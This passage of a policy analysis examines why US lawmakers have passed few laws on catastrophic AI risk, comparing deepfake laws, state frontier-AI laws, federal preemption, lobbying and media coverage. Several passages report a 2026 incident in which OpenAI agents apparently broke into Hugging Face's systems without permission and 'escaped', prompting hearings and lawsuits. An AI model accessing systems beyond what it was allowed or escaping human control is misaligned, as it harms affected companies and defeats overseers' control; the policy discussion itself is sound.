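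The gap for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks is smaller than it appears in the headline ranking. Both are in the upper half of the federal list by mentions and by detail, and weapons and cyberattacks may rank as high as 7th. Coverage could be greater still, because some national security documents are classified and therefore missing from AGORA. The shortfall is in binding duties on developers, which a count of documents doesn't measure.

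Nobody can yet tell whether a gap exists for competitive dynamics, which may be one of the best-covered risks or one of the most neglected, depending on what those 251 documents contain.

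## Explaining why few laws address catastrophic risk

Three US states have laws on frontier AI, while 48 have laws on pornographic deepfakes. Scholars, journalists and campaigners have offered several explanations for this kind of neglect. Many of them could be true at once, so it helps to consider which laws we would expect to see if each were true, and when legislators would have passed them.

### Victims and triggering events

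People usually care more about one named person in trouble than about a large number of possible victims. If legislators are the same, they are likely to act soon after a harm has a known victim and do little about a harm that nobody has suffered yet.

The deepfake laws fit this pattern. In October 2023 a classmate used AI to make nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, who then campaigned for a federal law. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and President Trump signed it the following May. Governments moved faster after Grok's users digitally undressed thousands of women and girls in the winter of 2025–26. The European Union and Minnesota have since banned tools that make such pictures.

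The first of two scares over frontier models in 2026 came in the spring, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved alarmingly good at hacking. In June the White House responded with a scheme for companies to give the government early access to new models. TechTarget, a trade publication on business technology, called the scheme one of the most significant government actions on AI to date and noted that it took a cybersecurity scare to produce it. But the scheme is voluntary, and no legislature voted on it.

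The second was the attack on Hugging Face in July. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI. He called the company's decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Members of both parties sent the company questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging Face*, 2026). On September 30 Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue AI", which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend.

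Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Krishnan (2026) describes this in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* as applying product liability, the rules that make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product. But Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the senators disagreed over whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. By early December, Congress had not passed any law in response.

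The incidents have drawn attention but have not yet led to a statute. Five months is too short to tell whether they will. The far less controversial federal act on training procurement officials took 445 days to become law, and a law that took as long after the July attack would be enacted around October 2027. Most state legislatures had also finished their 2026 sessions by July. Even so, the attack's victim was a company and nobody was hurt, so it lacked the human victims who built support for the deepfake laws.

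The three state frontier laws are harder to explain this way, because none followed a triggering event. California and New York enacted theirs in 2025, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, too early for the Hugging Face attack to have prompted it. Legislators can evidently pass preventive laws without a victim. But the California and New York laws require developers to do little more than publish a plan, follow it and report incidents, so legislators may still need a victim before they pass stricter ones.

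### Electoral reward

A politician who prevents a disaster may get no credit, because voters don't notice disasters that don't happen. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election returns with government spending on natural disasters. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, although it estimated that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. By the same reasoning, a legislator would gain little from preventing an AI catastrophe.

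Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that people neglect rare, enormous catastrophes for three main reasons. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example, and an unprecedented event has none (the "unavailability heuristic"). Their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims ("mass numbing"). And the threat of punishment or a lawsuit does little to discourage the worst risks, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be no court left to order it to ("underdeterrence").

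Hawley's proposal, which the senator summed up as "if you break it, you pay for it", has trouble deterring the largest harms. A company that breaks into another's servers can pay for the repairs, but no company can pay for a million deaths, so liability works best for smaller harms.

The public is often more worried than experts about familiar dangers. Wiener expects the public to be less worried than experts about rare catastrophes, and results from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel partly support this. The public thought a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050 was much less likely than experts did. But superforecasters, most of whom do not specialize in AI, thought it was even more likely than experts did. The difference may therefore depend more on how long people have thought about the question than on what they know about AI.

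The main challenge to this explanation is research on what voters say they want. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) point out in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that Healy and Malhotra measured election results rather than opinions. In their own national surveys, a large majority of Americans supported more spending on disaster prevention, preferred it to spending on relief, and favoured candidates who promised it. This support held when the questions mentioned higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Voters have also approved ballot measures on disaster prevention as often as those on other issues.

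Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters don't reward prevention because they rarely hear about it, whereas relief follows an event that is already in the news. They cite a study in which Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor told people what their state spent on disasters. On average, people wanted about six times as much, for preparedness as well as relief. State legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. If the same is true of AI, legislators may be neglecting a popular cause by mistake.

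All of these studies concern floods, storms and epidemics. Prevention should be easier for AI, because the developer pays for most of it and the taxpayer pays only for oversight. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reviews opinion research on AI and finds that concern about data security, autonomous weapons and biased hiring often crosses party lines. However, Democrats are more willing to have the government regulate, and recent surveys show the parties moving further apart. So voters worry about at least one catastrophic risk, autonomous weapons, as well as everyday ones.

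Voters' worries about jobs might also discourage AI laws. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) studied the 181 AI bills that state legislators introduced from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 (15%) became law. States were less likely to adopt an AI law when unemployment or inflation was higher. Parinandi and colleagues think legislators feared looking inattentive to people's jobs if they spent time on a technology that many voters expect to destroy jobs.

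That evidence is weak on catastrophic risk because the data end in August 2022, before the bills on frontier models. Unemployment was also highest in 2020, when the pandemic interrupted many legislative sessions, and those interruptions may explain part of the result. The inflation figure is national, so it is the same for every state in a given year, and its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other events that year.

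### Existing laws and agencies

Legislators can address voice-cloning fraud by adding a clause to a statute that police, prosecutors and judges already use. For loss of control over AI systems, they have no such statute to amend and no obvious agency to enforce a new one. If this difference affects which laws pass, we would expect legislators to act most on the AI risks that resemble problems they already regulate.

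TechTarget applies this argument to the Delphi survey. Security threats such as cyberattacks and AI-assisted weapons fit existing national security rules and have clearly responsible officials. Concentrated power and job losses build up through many separate decisions, with no single point of failure and no one clearly responsible.

Jacobson and colleagues call one version of this "subsystem shopping". AI touches so many fields that a bill's supporters can often choose which one to place it in, and they look for the one with the least resistance. In 2019, for example, Idaho considered a bill on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that the problem was theoretical. The sponsor then presented it as a transparency bill and dropped the requirement to show that the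 software was free of bias. The Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

In 2019, both parties in Illinois backed a law that made employers tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview to report the applicants' race and ethnicity. A group of Republicans voted against it, even though it contained no means of enforcement.

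These cases suggest that fitting a familiar category does not always help a bill, because the bill also inherits existing disputes about that subject. Bias by AI, for example, became part of a long dispute over race. Jacobson and colleagues found that the parties cooperate more readily when a bill treats AI as creating a new problem than when it treats AI as worsening one they already fight about. Loss of control is a very new problem, so bipartisan laws on it should have been easier to pass than ones on discrimination. The September hearing supports this, since Republicans and Democrats both pressed for action. Partisanship is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of laws on loss of control.

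Existing interest groups also encourage legislatures to pass many narrow laws. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* contrasts Colorado's single broad act with the approach of California, which in 2024 began passing separate laws on election deepfakes, training data and digital copies of performers, including one law for performers who have died. Actors have unions and estates to ask for such laws, but people who might die in a future catastrophe have no organization to do so.

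But the lack of an agency is not a serious obstacle when legislators want to act. California sends its incident reports to an emergency office, and New York put its AI oversight in a department that supervises banks. Having agencies does not guarantee legislation either. The United States has had competition law and agencies to enforce it for more than a century, yet almost no AI law addresses concentration of power. Legislators may think the older law is enough, or having an agency may make little difference on this subject.

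### Federal preemption

A state can regulate a company that does business within its borders, but a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, state law on the same matter. States may hesitate to pass ambitious AI laws if they expect Congress to override them or courts to strike them down. If this is deterring them, state activity should have shifted since December 2025 towards subjects that the federal government has promised to leave to the states.

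Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes most of the main steps, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds the one in June:

- On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money, the part not needed for building networks.
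- On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
- On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement. Under its theory, a law like Colorado's gives way wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.
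- On November 19 Trahan published a revised plan that would leave stronger state laws in force.

None of these steps is a statute. EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group that firmly opposes these measures, argues that the president and the commission have no authority to preempt state law. But its point about the president rests on the basic principle that federal law overrides state law only through the Constitution, acts of Congress, treaties and rules that agencies make under them. The commission's proposed statement is guidance, so it does not bind a court.

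A federal threat can influence states without having legal force. Colorado rewrote its act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits from xAI and the Justice Department, but the suits' influence is unclear because legislators had been trying to shrink the act since 2024. The shift in new state laws toward chatbots and child safety, which Brennen partly attributes to federal pressure, is better evidence that the threat had an effect. Still, it evidently didn't stop states that were determined to act. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois enacted a frontier law seven months later.

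The original FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft, would have restricted frontier laws more than any others. Broadband Breakfast reports that one section would have barred states from putting new duties on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. Transparency and incident reports are the main tools of California's and New York's frontier laws. The bill would have exempted general laws, protections for minors, rules for people and companies that use AI, and states' own purchasing, so most deepfake and chatbot laws would probably have survived.

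Trahan's revision would instead set a "floor", a minimum that states may exceed. If Congress required developers to report incidents within five days, New York's 72-hour limit would stand because it is stricter, but the federal limit would replace California's usual limit of 15 days. Under a "ceiling", the federal limit would replace both. A floor could lead to years of litigation, because a state law may be stricter on reporting but weaker on audits, and someone would have to decide whether it is more protective overall.

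Federal preemption can explain only part of why few laws address catastrophic risk. It has been a serious threat since 2025, but states passed few frontier AI laws before then too. It also can't explain why Congress has not acted, because preemption doesn't restrict Congress.

### Industry lobbying

A few companies would bear the cost of a law on frontier AI, so each has a strong reason to fight it, while the benefit would be spread thinly over everyone else. Lobbying is therefore likely to weaken the bills that cost developers most and leave alone those that punish individuals.

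Existing laws fit this prediction. California's legislature removed independent audits from SB 53 and raised its revenue threshold in response to opponents. Most deepfake laws target the people who make or share the images, so they cost AI companies almost nothing. Jacobson and colleagues found that lobbying on AI bills gradually became more coordinated as legislators moved from vague early proposals to specific ones.

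Their cases show that industry is rarely a single bloc. The American Bail Coalition, whose members stood to lose business to the prediction software, strongly supported Idaho's bill. In Colorado in 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms or asked for sweeping changes to it. Twelve consumer, civil rights and economic justice groups spoke for it. The bill passed on a party-line vote, which suggests that industry opposition can cost a bill one party's support without defeating it.

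Frontier developers are divided too. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, but Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it later endorsed SB 53. After the July attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Companies that have already paid for safeguards may want a law that makes competitors pay too, and companies that expect regulation anyway may prefer to help write it.

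Spending figures do not show how much lobbying affects legislation. Companies that lobby Congress must disclose their total spending each quarter and the bills they discussed, but not how much they spent on each bill. A large company's total also covers lobbying on taxes, trade and privacy. Even an exact figure for one AI bill would not show which clauses the lobbying changed.

Partisan disagreement is a rival explanation for why strong bills turn into disclosure laws. In a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, Jacobson and colleagues found that 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation of AI to softer oversight. Notice and consent rules were common ground between the parties. In a divided legislature, sponsors may therefore reduce a bill to disclosure requirements to win enough votes. This doesn't explain California, where Democrats have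 large enough majorities to pass a bill without Republicans. The governor's veto of SB 1047 and pressure from opponents are likelier causes there.

### What lawmakers hear

Lawmakers may not hear much about catastrophic risk, or may hear experts contradict one another. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment that tested how legislators respond to different kinds of information. In late 2021, the researchers and an AI think tank emailed each of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators one of six messages, chosen at random. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition with China. Others offered neutral facts about AI. A comparison group received only information about the think tank.

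Legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on a link or registered for or attended a webinar. Stories raised engagement by 30% over the comparison group, and neutral facts worked about as well. Economic and ethical themes attracted similar interest in both parties. Legislators from states with no AI law yet were more likely to respond, as were those in well-staffed legislatures.

Legislators don't ignore expert information, so a general dislike of experts can't explain why they neglect catastrophic risk. But specialists' warnings compete with stories that legislators find just as engaging. None of the stories that Schiff and Schiff mention involved a system out of control, and until July 2026 supporters of a law on that risk had no well-known case that was as dramatic. The experiment can't show whether such a story leads to laws, because clicking on an email is very different from voting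 for a bill.

The survey of 129 legislators also suggests that they were willing to listen to academics. On average, both parties ranked academics second in importance among seven sources on ethical questions, and third on security and competition. Most legislators (65%) thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, and the parties did not differ significantly on this. But fewer supported requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products (45%) than supported privacy laws (64%). Under 2% of the legislators invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

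News coverage is another channel. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers articles in English from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o found 12,385 that reported harm from AI and sorted the harms into the seven groups of the same MIT taxonomy. The next table gives each group's share of the American articles. An article can count in several groups.

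| Group of risks | Share of US articles |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% |

Privacy and security, and human-computer interaction, which covers overreliance on AI, came last in the six countries overall.

News coverage does not closely match the AI laws American lawmakers have passed. Socioeconomic harm, which includes inequality and power centralization, got the most coverage, but lawmakers have passed very few laws on it. Companion chatbots became the fastest-growing subject of state AI law even though the related risk of overreliance got little coverage. Timing explains some of this mismatch, because the articles studied stop just as lawsuits over teenagers' use of chatbots began to attract attention.

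The American press covered the system safety group as much as discrimination, but that group combines unreliable software with systems that pursue their own goals, and the study does not count them separately. In the study's examples, right-wing outlets wrote about AI wiping out humanity or escaping human control, while left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. Only 5.8% of the American articles came from outlets in the right-wing category, so legislators who read mostly other sources may have seen little about loss of control. The researchers could collect only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, and those behind paywalls are missing.

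Expert disagreement may explain the lack of laws better than the amount of coverage does. The 2022 forecasting tournament produced two estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, and they differed by a factor of eight. Newsom's veto message for SB 1047 called for rules based on evidence, as one would expect if such disagreement influenced him. Yet the experts in the Delphi study largely agreed that developers and governments are responsible for reducing the risks. Lawmakers often regulate under greater uncertainty, and disagreement about probability doesn't justify leaving out inexpensive precautions.

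### The case that lawmakers are acting reasonably

A sensible legislature might also pass few laws on catastrophic risk, although each cause so far treats the lack of them as a failure. It would start with harms that are happening now and that it knows how to reduce. For example, a ban on sexual deepfakes gives police a clear offence to enforce and victims a way to have pictures removed. Nobody has a comparably proven method for ensuring that an advanced AI system shares human goals.

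General laws also cover some of the largest risks, such as biological weapons and hacking, and *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* cautions that low coverage in AI documents doesn't prove that protection is inadequate. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the September hearing that existing laws may already offer some ways to take action against developers. A day earlier, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under California's computer access law. The group is seeking an order that would bar the company's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, but not damages. According to Liu, OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

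Counting the states that have frontier AI laws also makes the gap in regulation look larger than it is, because each new law mostly binds the same few companies. A legislature in Idaho or Vermont could therefore reasonably spend its time on other issues.

Finally, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, the expert rankings measure how dangerous a risk is, not what a law could do about it. A legislator could agree that power centralization is among the gravest risks and still have no good bill to introduce. Wiener adds that hasty precautions can create catastrophic risks. A law that slowed only American developers might let less cautious developers elsewhere take the lead, a fear that divided the senators in September.

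Critics answer that regulators of other dangerous industries don't wait for certainty. Russell Twilligear, an AI developer interviewed by TechTarget, said that regulators in aviation, nuclear power or medicine would respond immediately to risks this high. The comparison is imperfect because aviation regulators can learn from a long record of crashes. But Wiener argues that the lack of such experience is the best reason for precaution. Societies can improve their rules after small accidents, but after a large enough catastrophe it may be too late.

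The defence of lawmakers is convincing for discrimination and the use of AI in ordinary crime, where older laws already cover much of the harm. It is weaker for loss of control. Engineers do not know how to guarantee an AI system's goals, but they can isolate a test computer, record what an agent does and call in outside inspectors. SB 1047 contained several such measures, so legislators had practical steps they could enact. The July attack also weakened the claim that the danger is far off.

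### Why misuse gets more attention than loss of control

Federal documents mention weapons and cyberattacks about three times as often as they mention AI systems that pursue their own goals, and they give specific measures for the former nearly five times as often. The difference is smaller in the state frontier laws and the European code, which name both dangers. A good explanation should account for the federal difference, but several proposed causes can't because they apply equally to both dangers.

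| Proposed cause | Does it favour laws on misuse? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and events | Partly | Cyberattacks have had many victims, but AI-made biological weapons have had none |
| Electoral reward | No | Voters see neither disaster if a law prevents it |
| Existing laws and agencies | Yes | Misuse has a human offender, and police and security agencies already pursue such people |
| Federal preemption | No | It would remove state duties on developers whichever risk they address |
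| Industry lobbying | Partly | Punishing users costs developers little, but duties on developers are costly for either risk |
| News coverage | Partly | Misuse gets more coverage, although the groups are too broad for a close comparison |
| Expert disagreement | Yes | Some experts doubt that AI systems can have goals of their own, but nobody doubts that criminals do |
| Lack of a known remedy | Partly | Misalignment has no proven remedy, but containment is well understood |

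Fit with existing law is the best supported of these explanations because it also accounts for the response when loss of control led to an incident. Hawley proposed product liability, the advocacy group sued under a law against unauthorized computer access, and California's attorney general turned to consumer protection and public nuisance law. Each treated the agents' escape as a familiar kind of wrong for which a company could be blamed. That let them act within months, but it meant arguing over the damage after the agents had escaped.
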